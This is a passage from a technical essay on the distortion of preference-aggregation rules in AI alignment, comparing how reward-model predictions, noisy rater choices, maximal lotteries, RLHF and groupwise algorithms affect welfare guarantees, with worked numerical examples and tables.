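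If the ranking-only lottery in the mixing rule has a distortion of D, mixing with p = 1/2 improves the guarantee whenever (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) is below D, where δ is the relative error of the predictions. If the error is larger than expected, the distortion is still at most 2D. For a hundred responses, D is 20, so the predictions help if the relative error is below about 90%. For four responses, D is 2.19, so the error must be below about 37%. The predictions must be more accurate for a shorter list because the rankings alone give a better guarantee.

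### A prediction that voters can check

None of these errors can be measured from rankings, since η, ε and δ all depend on the raters' true utilities. A recent result on approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, uses a prediction that is much easier to check. Frank and Peters (2026), in *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, suppose that voters see a poll predicting what share of people rank each candidate first. The protocol has three steps:

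1. Fix a threshold k between 0 and 1.
2. Each voter goes down their own ranking and approves candidates until the approved ones have a combined poll share of at least k.
3. The candidate with the most approvals wins.

With an exact poll, the best threshold is about 0.38, and the metric distortion is then at most 2 + √5, or about 4.2. To measure the poll's error, Frank and Peters look at every group of candidates that makes up the top of some voter's ranking. The error ε is the largest difference between the predicted and actual share of first choices for such a group. The distortion is then at most the larger of

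(2 − k)/k and (3 − k − ε)/(1 − k − ε)

When k is 0.38, this is about 4.9 if ε is 0.1 and 5.8 if ε is 0.2, so a small error weakens the guarantee only slightly. The second expression grows without limit as ε approaches 1 − k, so the threshold should be lower when the poll is unreliable.

Frank and Peters also calculate how many people a poll needs to include. With 100,000 voters and ten candidates, a random sample of 876 is enough to keep ε below 0.1 with a probability of 95%. Even if the random sample is tiny, the distortion averages at most about 7.5 over all possible samples of that size.

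The proof relies on distances between voters and candidates, so it gives no guarantee for unit-sum utilities. It also assumes that everybody follows the protocol. But it does show the advantage of predicting something observable. Asking more people for their first choice is enough to check the poll, but collecting more rankings would never reveal η.

### Why accuracy on pairs doesn't limit the error

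High accuracy on pairs, the

 usual measure developers use to judge a reward model, doesn't guarantee a low η. The rules require predicted utilities that agree with every rater's ranking, so the predictions never put a pair in the wrong order, but η can still take any value from 1 to m² for the first-place rule. In the earlier example with 1,000 raters and a distortion of 459, the predictions didn't contradict any ranking, but η was about 92.

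A pooled reward model can order most pairs of responses correctly and still give the highest score to a bad response. Suppose its scores put a hundred responses in the right order of total welfare, except that a worthless response comes first instead of last. Only the 99 pairs that include this response are in the wrong order, out of 4,950, so the model is 98% accurate. But if we choose the highest-scoring response, we get the worthless one. With ten responses, the same mistake would reduce accuracy to 80%.

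Low accuracy can also be harmless. If several responses are almost equally good, a model can order them at random with hardly any loss of welfare.

In 2024, Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that low training error in reward learning does not guarantee low regret. The training error is an average over the data, so a response that is rare in the data hardly affects it. A policy trained to maximise the learned reward may still produce that response most of the time.

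In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The reward model's error rate is the share of random pairs it puts in the wrong order, with ties counted as half an error. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that for any method of selecting a response by its score, there are cases in which the error rate is close to zero and the loss in expected reward is arbitrarily large. In their construction, the reward model gives the same top score to a group of responses, a few of which are worthless, so the scores can't be used to rule those out. Multiplying all the true rewards by a large number then makes the loss as large as one likes without changing the order of any pair.

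Unit-sum utilities can't be rescaled this way, so the loss in mean welfare can't exceed 1. But even with a fixed scale, an accurate model can still choose a worthless response, as in the example with a hundred responses.

Sriraman and Block obtain a positive result by changing the goal. Instead of expected reward, they consider the win rate, the probability that the selected response is better than one drawn at random from the original model. The loss in win rate, compared with some better policy, is at most of order

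N · ε · log(1/ε)

plus a term that depends on how rarely the original model produces responses as good as that policy's. The first term grows with N because a longer list gives the reward model more opportunities to pick a response that it wrongly scores highly. They also propose a variant that draws at random from the top-scoring fraction of the responses, so that the loss no longer increases with N.

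They argue that the win rate is the more meaningful goal, because people supply only comparisons and there may be no true numerical reward behind them. Someone who accepts this has little reason to predict utilities. But a developer who wants to maximise total welfare needs more than a bound on the win rate, because win rates don't determine total welfare.

### What benchmark scores predict

Even if accuracy doesn't limit the error in theory, more accurate reward models might still do better in practice. Several recent studies test this, and their results depend on how they use the reward model.

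Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduce *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. To see whether the scores matter in practice, they used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on these tasks.

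The link was much weaker when they used reward models for training. They trained the same language model with 17 different reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before training. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, bringing the average close to 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had been built from a different language model than the one being trained, hardly helped.

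*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the gaps between scores. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the language model's current average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, each update is tiny. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold reduction in variance therefore raises this minimum time about tenfold, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

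To test this, they used an existing reward model as the "true" reward and trained a language model with each of six others. They made one of the six by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with models that ordered only about 60% to 66% of the language model's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of −0.28 with accuracy on those outputs and 0.83 with reward variance. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because they included the artificial model. Accuracy also matters more in longer training runs, where an inaccurate reward model can eventually make the true reward fall.

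*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors do harm during training. An error about a response that the language model almost never produces has little effect. How far below average a bad response scores usually doesn't matter either, because training makes it less likely anyway. Some errors even help. Training can get stuck on a mediocre response that is common at the start, so scoring it too low speeds up progress towards better ones.

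One study adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore misorderings that are probably harmless, then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but none of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative.

Ma and colleagues ranked several personalised reward models, which could supply per-rater predictions, on three benchmarks and compared these rankings with the models' rankings in actual use. Their own benchmark matched actual use most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for training. For the two older benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. These values are all consistent with a comparison of six models, and with so few models even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

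| Study | Measure of the reward model | Use | Correlation with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Razin and colleagues | Accuracy on the language model's own outputs | Training | −0.28 |
| Razin and colleagues | Variance of scores | Training | 0.83 |
| Shang and colleagues | Ranking accuracy, ordinary or adjusted | Training | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
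| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy on personal preferences | Best-of-N | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy on personal preferences | Training | 0.37 |

The rules discussed here choose from a fixed list, as best-of-N sampling does, so it is the closer comparison. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, whatever the gaps between its scores. That makes the correlation of 0.87 encouraging, but most of the tasks used to measure it have right or wrong answers. When raters disagree about what they want, there may be no single correct order, so the weak correlations for personal preferences are more relevant.

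A benchmark can also test the reasons behind a reward model's choice. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before they judge. The accuracy of their choices only weakly predicted how well a language model did after training. A stricter score that also considers whether the reasons are sound had a correlation of 0.947 with the results on one benchmark. A reward model that picks the right response for the wrong reasons is probably less reliable on new responses.

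None of these studies measures raters' utilities. They judge results by answer keys or another reward model, so they don't show how large η, ε or δ is. Calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, comes a little closer to measuring utilities because it depends on the gaps between scores. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) converts the scores of reward models from RewardBench 2 into probabilities that each of four responses is the correct one. The better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, so a developer can't infer one from the other. Even perfect calibration would leave β unknown.

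## How well can rankings do without predicted utilities?

How accurate predictions must be to help depends on what rankings guarantee without them. The guarantees used so far, such as plurality's 51 for ten responses and the stable lottery rule's 20 for a hundred, assume that raters rank without error and that we know nothing about their utilities except that they sum to 1. Under other assumptions, rankings alone can do much better, so predictions must be more accurate to improve on them. Real choices are noisy, and the noise carries some information about how strongly people feel. Utilities may also depend on a few features we can measure.

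### What noisy choices reveal about intensity

Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1 but need not sum to 1. They also assume that β is the same for every rater and that the number of raters is unlimited. β determines how often a rater chooses a response worth 0 over one worth 1, which is 27% of the time if β is 1 and about 0.7% if β is 5.

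The earlier example of a united and a divided population showed that pooled win rates don't determine which response has the higher total utility. They do limit how far apart two totals can be. For one rater, let t = u(x) − u(y) be the difference in utility between responses x and y, and let s = σ(β) − 1/2. The argument replaces the logistic curve with straight lines:

1. If t is positive or zero, the curve bends downwards and stays below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/4. So σ(βt) − 1/2 is at most (β/4)t.
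2. If t is negative, the curve bends upwards and stays below the straight line joining its values at t = −1 and t = 0, which has slope s. So σ(βt) − 1/2 is at most s·t.
3. Since s is never more than β/4, one inequality covers both cases: σ(β[u(x) − u(y)]) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)u(x) − s·u(y).
4. The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so averaging over raters gives

(win rate of x against y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)w(x) − s·w(y)

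where w is mean welfare, as before. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left-hand side is not negative, so w(y) is at most β/(4s) times w(x). Writing out s gives

w(y)/w(x) ≤ (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

A response that won at least half of its comparisons with each rival would therefore have a distortion no higher than this. Often no such response exists, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, every response loses to another.

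### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery avoids this problem. It is a distribution over responses such that a response drawn from it wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons with any rival. In the circular example, it gives each response a probability of one third. A maximal lottery always exists, by the minimax theorem. If x is drawn from the lottery and y is the best response, the inequality above holds on average over the draws, so the lottery's expected welfare has the same guarantee.

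Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery through a game between two models, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. It doesn't require knowing β, and because it needs only win rates, it suits ordinary feedback data better than the stable lottery rule, which needs every rater's full ranking.

The last column below uses the condition from the previous section for when mixing in predictions with p = 1/2 improves the guarantee.

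| β | How often a rater chooses a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Predictions help if their relative error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.1 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.5 | 43% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0 | 67% |

Gölz and colleagues suggest a mistake rate of 1% as an illustration. That makes β about 4.6 and the distortion about 2.34, however many responses there are.

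The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because a rater who always chooses the better response, however slight the difference, shows which response is better but not by how much. The bound increases without limit as β grows. But very noisy raters produce win rates that are all close to 50%, so the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart grows roughly as 1/β².

### A loss that more raters cannot remove

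No rule can do better than maximal lotteries in the worst case if each rater supplies only one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct populations that look identical in the data. Suppose β is 5 and there are 101 responses. About 2.5% of raters value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value A at 0 and each of the remaining responses at 0.01. A's supporters nearly always choose it, while the other raters choose against it slightly more than half the time. The share of supporters is set so that these effects cancel, which makes either response equally likely to win in every comparison. The data would look the same if any other response had A's place.

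A rule therefore can't find A except by luck. A's mean welfare is about 0.025 and every other response's is about 0.01, so the distortion is about 2.5. The unit-sum assumption would not help, because both groups' utilities already add up to 1.

The absolute loss in this example is only about 0.015 per rater, but a similar construction can produce a larger one. If 46% of raters value A at 1 and the other 54% value everything else at 0.5, all comparisons are again even. The loss is then 0.19 per rater, even though the distortion is just 1.7.

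Asking each rater for a second comparison could help. In the example with 101 responses, if every rater compares A with two different rivals and makes independent errors, A wins both comparisons 25.6% of the time, rather than the 25% expected from coin flips, because the same few people choose it each time. With enough raters, a rule could use this pattern to identify A. Maximal lotteries and the Borda count could not, because they pool all comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still applies to every rule that gives a response at most a 1/m chance of winning if it loses to each of its rivals. To do better, a rule must sometimes give such a response a higher chance.

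### Why plurality and Borda change places

For exact rankings and unit-sum utilities, plurality has the best possible order of distortion among deterministic rules, while the Borda count has unbounded distortion. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, find that noise reverses this. They assume that a rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^(βu), then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists.

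They prove that the Borda count has a distortion of at most β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), exactly twice that of maximal lotteries. This bound is about 5.1 when β is 5 and about 10 when β is 10. It also holds for Copeland's rule, which chooses the response that beats the most rivals in majority votes. Gölz and colleagues had shown that Borda's distortion is at most the square of the maximal lotteries figure, and their bound is lower when β is below about 3.8. For large β, neither Borda nor Copeland can guarantee a distortion much below β, so in the worst case both have about twice the distortion of maximal lotteries.

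The Borda count does better here because a response that everybody ranks second must now have some value. If it had none, raters would rank it above other worthless responses only half the time.

Plurality has a different weakness. Similar responses split the vote. Suppose β is 5 and there are 51 responses. Fifty of them are worth 1 to 97% of raters and 0 to the rest. The last response, Z, is worth 1 to the other 3% and 0 to everyone else. The large group spreads its first-place votes over fifty responses, so each gets about 2.0% of the total. Z gets about 2.3% and wins, with a distortion of 32. Alipour and Goyal show that plurality's distortion can be of order e^β or m, whichever is smaller. Outputting a random rater's first choice has a distortion of order m.

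Randomising matters less here than with exact rankings. Alipour and Goyal prove that, for large β, any deterministic rule that uses only majority results, or margins rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5β/8. Maximal lotteries, which are randomised, achieve about β/2.

### Does standard RLHF lose more?

A pooled reward model orders responses by Borda score, so RLHF with no penalty for departing from the original model (the reference model) would choose the Borda winner, and the bounds above would apply. Gölz and colleagues prove that when the trained model must stay close to the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, even compared with the best policy that stays equally close. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this constraint because its proof requires only that a mixture of two permitted policies is also permitted.

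Here is a version of their construction with β = 10:

| Utility | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 4,999 raters in 5,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| To one rater in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A is worth about 0.1 on average and B about 0.0002. Both almost always lose to C, but B wins 0.025% of its comparisons with C and A wins only 0.022%, because the one rater who loves B chooses it nearly every time. So if almost all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores B slightly higher than A. A beats B in 73% of their direct comparisons, but there are too few of these to change the scores.

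Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often and C hardly ever. The constraint allows the trained model to put all its probability on A or B, but not on C. RLHF favours B, so its distortion is about 500. Nash learning uses the direct comparisons between A and B, and its distortion can't exceed 5.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) answer this question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author, Nika Haghtalab, with the earlier paper. They study a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores before training. This method's distortion is of order β, the same order as for Nash learning, if the compared responses come from the reference model. Otherwise, in a representative case, it is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. B is a limit on the logarithm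 of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. A thousandfold mismatch corresponds to a B of about 7.

They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not a basic property of RLHF. The example with A, B and C supports this. If the reference model gave C a probability of one in a million, RLHF could raise it to about 7% under the constraint that Gölz and colleagues use. Since C is worth far more than A or B, this would reduce the distortion to about 1.1. The distortion gets close to 500 only if C's probability is far below 10^(−100). A particular long response can easily be that improbable, but a whole type of response rarely is. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* likewise describes the loss as fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

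Standard RLHF with clipping is a reasonable alternative for a developer who collects comparisons of the reference model's own outputs, although the result gives only the order of its distortion, not a number that can be compared with 2.5. A developer who reuses preference data on other models' responses has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for any β if the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

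### Guarantees for groups of users

A policy with high average welfare can still serve some groups badly. Many chatbots have information about their users, such as their settings or past conversations, and can vary their responses accordingly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this information to extend the guarantee of maximal lotteries to every group in a list chosen in advance.

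If no two groups overlapped, a developer could find a maximal lottery for each. But a user may be a parent, over 50 and an expert, and can receive only one response. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group would leave very little data for each. Their algorithm handles overlapping groups as follows:

1. It keeps a lottery and a weight for each group.
2. When a user arrives, it averages the lotteries of the user's groups according to their weights.
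3. The user compares two responses. The algorithm updates the lotteries of all the user's groups towards responses that do well against the current policy, and raises the weights of groups whose lotteries would have done better than the average.
4. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

With enough data, no fixed lottery wins more than half of its comparisons against this policy within any group. The earlier inequality then applies to each group separately, so every group's distortion is at most about 2.5 if β is 5. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

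Brodkey and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for groups whose members mostly agree. Let R be the average utility members would get from their individual favourites, minus the welfare of the group's best lottery. With unlimited data, the policy's welfare falls short of that lottery's by at most (D − 1)R, where D is the worst-case distortion. Suppose β is 5, the best lottery gives members 0.80 on average, and their favourites would give them 0.85. The shortfall is then at most 0.08, and the distortion at most 1.11. The result also holds for an ordinary maximal lottery over a whole population, so the worst case of 2.5 occurs only where people disagree substantially.

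The experiment tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with the rescaled ratings treated as utilities. Training used the ratings only to simulate one comparison per person. Welfare was then measured directly from the ratings of people left out of training. The six overlapping groups were all participants and groups defined by age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each group's distortion is relative to its own best lottery.

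| Average distortion of the worst-off group | Four coffees, human ratings | Six answers, AI-generated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning was worse for the worst-off group than serving coffees at random. It raised average welfare by moving towards what most people liked, which left some groups worse off. In the other study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while role-playing people of different ages, education levels and tastes. Two of the answers were wrong, so choosing at random did badly.

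These figures come from simulated choices that followed the ratings exactly, with ties broken by coin toss. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theory gives no guarantee. Results were similar with β = 4, at 1.09 for the groupwise algorithm and 1.27 for Nash learning. The experiment also kept all policies, including the benchmarks, fairly close to choosing each option with equal probability, which limits how large the distortion can get. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement, after seeing some of the data. Still, the gain over Nash learning is large enough to suggest that knowing which groups a user belongs to can replace some of what per-rater predictions would provide.

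### Utilities that depend on a few features

Structure in the utilities can improve the guarantees even if rankings are exact. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* describes each response by d non-negative features, such as brevity or technical detail, that sum to 1. Each rater has d non-negative weights that also sum to 1, and the rater's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. The responses must also be varied enough that some mixture of them has features equal to the rater's weights.

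If there are as many responses as features, and each response consists entirely of one feature, the model is the same as unit-sum. With fewer features than responses, the distortion can depend on d instead of m. As noted earlier, a version of the stable lottery rule achieves a distortion of order √d. Plurality doesn't benefit in the same way, because its distortion still grows with the number of responses. A modified plurality rule removes this dependence by first making a shortlist of the response with the most of each feature, then choosing the one on the shortlist that most raters prefer to the others. Its distortion is of order d³ at most:

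1. Every rater gives some feature a weight of at least 1/d. Since a mixture of responses matches the rater's weights, at least one response has 1/d or more of that feature.
2. The shortlisted response with the most of that feature is therefore worth at least 1/d² to the rater.
3. The shortlist has at most d responses, so the winner is the favourite of at least n/d raters. Its welfare is at least n/d³, while no response has welfare above n.

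No deterministic rule can do better than order d². With ten features, these guarantees are no better than the ones for ten responses under unit-sum, but they stay the same if there are a thousand responses. Adding a near-duplicate response doesn't weaken them either.

### Finding the least-distorting response

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* also shows how to find the response with the lowest distortion for a particular set of rankings. A response's total welfare, W, depends only on the raters' average weights, and each reported preference limits what a rater's weights can be. For a response a and a rival b, a linear program finds the smallest value of W(a) − k·W(b) that these limits allow for a given k. If that value is not negative, a always has at least k times b's welfare. Repeating this with different values of k finds the largest k that works for each rival. The distortion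 of a is the reciprocal of the smallest of these values, and the rule chooses the response with the lowest distortion.

For example, suppose 60 raters rank A, B, C and 40 rank C, B, A. The responses have two features, brevity and detail, with values of (0.9, 0.1) for A, (0.5, 0.5) for B and (0.1, 0.9) for C. The 60 raters must give brevity a weight of at least 0.5, and the 40 must give it at most 0.5. The average weight on brevity is therefore between 0.3 and 0.8.

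| | Lowest and highest mean welfare | Distortion if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 to 0.74 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.26 to 0.66 | 2.8 |

The best choice is B, which nobody ranks first. It is safe here because it is worth 0.5 to every rater whatever their weights, but with unit-sum utilities any cautious rule would have to reject it. A similar program finds the best lottery, which in this example chooses B 86% of the time and A otherwise, and has a distortion of 1.4. Both programs work with scattered comparisons as well as full rankings.

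The paper tests these methods on film ratings from MovieLens and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. It derives the films' features from the ratings and the statements' features from a language model's numerical representation of the text. The optimised rules had the lowest worst-case distortion in both tests, and their advantage seemed to increase with the number of features. Distortion on these data fell as features were added, although the theoretical lower bounds rise. Even plurality did surprisingly well when distortion was measured against one fixed set of utilities.

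The guarantees hold only if people's utilities are weighted sums of the chosen features. Rankings can sometimes show that they aren't, when no set of weights reproduces a rater's order. But with enough features, some set of weights will fit almost any ranking, so this check becomes useless. Choosing the features is also a kind of prediction, since it assumes which properties of a response could matter to people.

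### Why the bounds are not directly comparable

The 2.5 for maximal lotteries and the 20 for a stable lottery over a hundred responses rest on different assumptions, so they are not directly comparable.

| | Exact rankings, unit-sum | Noisy choices | Linear utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raters report | Full rankings without errors | One or more comparisons each, with Bradley–Terry errors | Full rankings without errors |
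| Each rater's utilities | Sum to 1 | Between 0 and 1 | Weighted sums of d known features |
| Number of raters | Any | Very large | Any |
| Best randomised rule | Order √m | About β/2 for large β | Order √d |
| Best deterministic rule | Order m² | At most about β for large β | Between order d² and order d³ |

The scale of utilities matters most for this comparison. Unit-sum utilities also lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee for noisy choices covers them, but a realistic β may be much higher. With ten responses, the average utility is 0.1. If a rater chooses a response worth 0.2 over one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, β is about 22 and maximal lotteries guarantee only 11. The bound depends on β times the highest utility any rater has for any response, so if nobody values a response at more than 0.4, the guarantee improves to 4.4.

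Raters also differ in how carefully they choose. The straight-line argument still works if β varies, but the tangent then comes from the most reliable raters and the value of s from the least reliable. If β ranges from 2 to 10, the guarantee is 6.6, compared with 5.0 if β is 10 for everyone. A more serious problem would be raters who reliably follow a mild preference, for instance by always choosing the shorter answer, since their comparisons look the same as those of people who care a great deal.

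Noise also affects the rules that use predictions. The proof that the first-place rule is robust assumes that the response a rater puts first is worth at least 1/m to that rater. Suppose a rater with a β of 5 values one of ten responses at 1 and the rest at 0. Under Alipour and Goyal's ranking model, this rater puts a worthless response first about 6% of the time, so the proof no longer holds. The mixing rule avoids this problem because its ranking-only half can be a maximal lottery. With p = 1/2 and a β of 5, its distortion is at most 1.4 if the predictions are right and 5.1 if they are arbitrary, compared with 2.5 for the maximal lottery alone.

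## Do the guarantees hold when the reward model is systematically biased?

The effect of a prediction error depends on its cause as well as its size. Some errors are unrelated across raters. Others are systematic, meaning the reward model makes the same mistake about every rater, a whole group of raters, or every response with a certain feature. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove systematic errors.

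The robustness guarantees cover every possible prediction, so they cover biased ones too. The other guarantees are more fragile.

| Guarantee | What it assumes about the predictions | If the reward model is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of the first-place and shortlist rules | They agree with the rankings and sum to 1 | Still holds |
| Robustness of the pooled and mixing rules | Nothing | Still holds |
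| Consistency of the first-place and shortlist rules | They are exactly right | No longer applies |
| Consistency of the pooled rule | They put the responses in the right order of welfare | Applies only if the bias leaves the order unchanged |
| Consistency of the mixing rule | They put the best response first | Applies only if the best response stays first |
| Distortion of at most m·η·ρ | They agree with the rankings and sum to 1 | Still holds, but η may stay high however many raters there are |

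The conversion described earlier makes any scores agree with the rankings and sum to 1, so a developer can meet the first row's condition even with a badly biased model. Every row also assumes that the rankings are true, and we keep that assumption for now.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose the model's prediction of each rater's utility for a response is typically wrong by 0.2, in a random direction and independently for each rater. The errors partly cancel when averaged over n raters, so the typical error in mean welfare is 0.2/√n. If the model also overrates the response by 0.05 for every rater, that adds 0.05 to the estimate of mean welfare, however many raters there are.

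| Raters | Typical error from noise | Error from shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

With more than 16 raters, the bias is the larger problem, even though it started at a quarter of the size. It is also large enough to affect the guarantee. For ten responses, the earlier bound for choosing the response with the highest predicted welfare is 1.7 if the error in mean welfare is 0.02, but there is no bound if the error is 0.05.

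Alipour and Goyal apply the same averaging argument to raters who misperceive their own utilities. If the misperceptions are independent and average to zero, mean perceived welfare converges to mean true welfare as the number of raters grows. The argument fails if raters tend to err in the same direction.

Averaging also reduces noise less when raters' errors are correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgements shift under stressful working conditions. Their illustrative example has 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These raters are only as informative as about 48 independent ones, so averaging would reduce noise of 0.2 to 0.029, compared with 0.006 if all 1,000 were independent. If every pair of raters has a correlation of 0.1, then by a formula in *Odds Law* (2026) they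 are never more informative than ten independent raters, however many there are, and the noise never falls below 0.063. Nobody has measured these correlations among the people who rate model outputs.

Converting scores to utilities can turn noise into bias. If true and predicted utilities each sum to 1, a rater who is indifferent between ten responses has a true utility of 0.1 for each. Predictions that agree with the rater's ranking can't give the top-ranked response less than 0.1, so any error about that response is an overestimate. A rater who values only their favourite has a true utility of 1 for it, so any error about it is an underestimate. Noisy predictions therefore tend to understate how much raters differ in the strength of their preferences, which is the information the predictions are meant to supply.

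Random errors in the training data can have a similar effect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models after swapping a share of the preference labels at random. When half were swapped, the labels contained no information about which response was better, but the resulting model still tended to score longer responses higher. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels.

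### Three kinds of bias

The least harmful bias multiplies every rater's predicted utility for their favourite by the same factor. It leaves η at 1, and the first-place and shortlist rules make the same choice as they would without it.

Few real biases are that simple, since a favourite's predicted utility has to stay between 1/m and 1. A wrong value of β, for example, moves all utilities towards or away from 1/m. If the model shrinks every difference from 1/m to a fraction c of its true size, then

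F̂(a) = c × F(a) + (1 − c) × (plurality score of a)/m

A smaller c therefore makes the first-place rule behave more like plurality. In the earlier example with 60 and 40 raters, the rule switches from B, the best response, to A when c falls below about 0.36. A smaller c does not affect rules that use total predicted welfare.

A bonus for a response feature, such as length, is more harmful. For example, if 100 raters compare a long response with a short one, the model might add 0.1 to the long response's utility and subtract 0.1 from the short one's for every rater.

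| | Long, true | Short, true | Long, predicted | Short, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 55 raters | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Each of 45 raters | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 52 | 48 |

The bonus makes both the first-place rule and the highest predicted total pick the long response, whereas accurate predictions would lead both to pick the short one. The predictions with the bonus still agree with all 100 rankings, so checking them against the rankings would not reveal the bias.

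The length bonus reverses a rater's ranking only if the rater prefers the short response by less than 0.2. Suppose a rater values the short response at 0.55 and the long one at 0.45, but the model predicts 0.45 and 0.55. Isotonic regression replaces both predictions with 0.5, which halves the error for that rater. It doesn't reduce the error for raters whose rankings the model already predicts correctly. A developer could also check the scores before this correction. If they reverse raters' rankings mostly in favour of longer responses, the model probably has a length bonus.

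The model can understate how strongly one group feels without contradicting any ranking. It can shrink all of the group's utilities towards 1/m, and as long as they don't become equal, every member's order stays the same. This could easily happen to people who answer less consistently, perhaps because they are reading in a second language, since a Bradley–Terry fit can't distinguish inconsistency from indifference. Evidence of this bias has to come from outside the rankings. Halpern and colleagues mention one possible source, the time a rater takes to compare two responses, which can indicate how strong the preference is.

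### The same rankings and predictions with a different truth

In the example with 60 and 40 raters, predictions improved on plurality. In this version the rankings and predictions are the same, but the model greatly understates how much the 60 care and overstates how much the 40 do.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted utility to each of 60 raters, who rank A, B, C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
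| True utility to each of them | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Predicted utility to each of 40 raters, who rank B, C, A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| True utility to each of them | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Predicted first-place welfare | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| True first-place welfare | 54 | 16 | 0 |
| Predicted total welfare | 24 | 57 | 19 |
| True total welfare | 64 | 22 | 14 |

The first-place rule chooses B, which has a welfare of 22, while A has 64, so the distortion is about 2.9. Plurality would have chosen A, the best response.

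The prediction error η is the ratio of B's true shortfall to its predicted one. B's true first-place welfare is 16 and the highest is 54, so its true shortfall is 54/16 = 3.375. Its predicted shortfall is 1 because the model ranks it first. This gives η = 3.375 and a bound m·η·ρ of 3 × 3.375 × 1, or about 10.1. The actual distortion is well within this bound and also below the earlier worst case of 5.5 for choosing B on these rankings.

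With 60,000 and 40,000 raters instead of 60 and 40, η would still be 3.375. The developer also sees the same data whether the predictions are right or wrong:

| Choice | Welfare if the predictions are right | Welfare if the model has misjudged both groups |
|---|---|---|
| B (first-place rule) | 57 | 22 |
| A (plurality) | 24 | 64 |
| A or B by coin toss | 40.5 | 43 |

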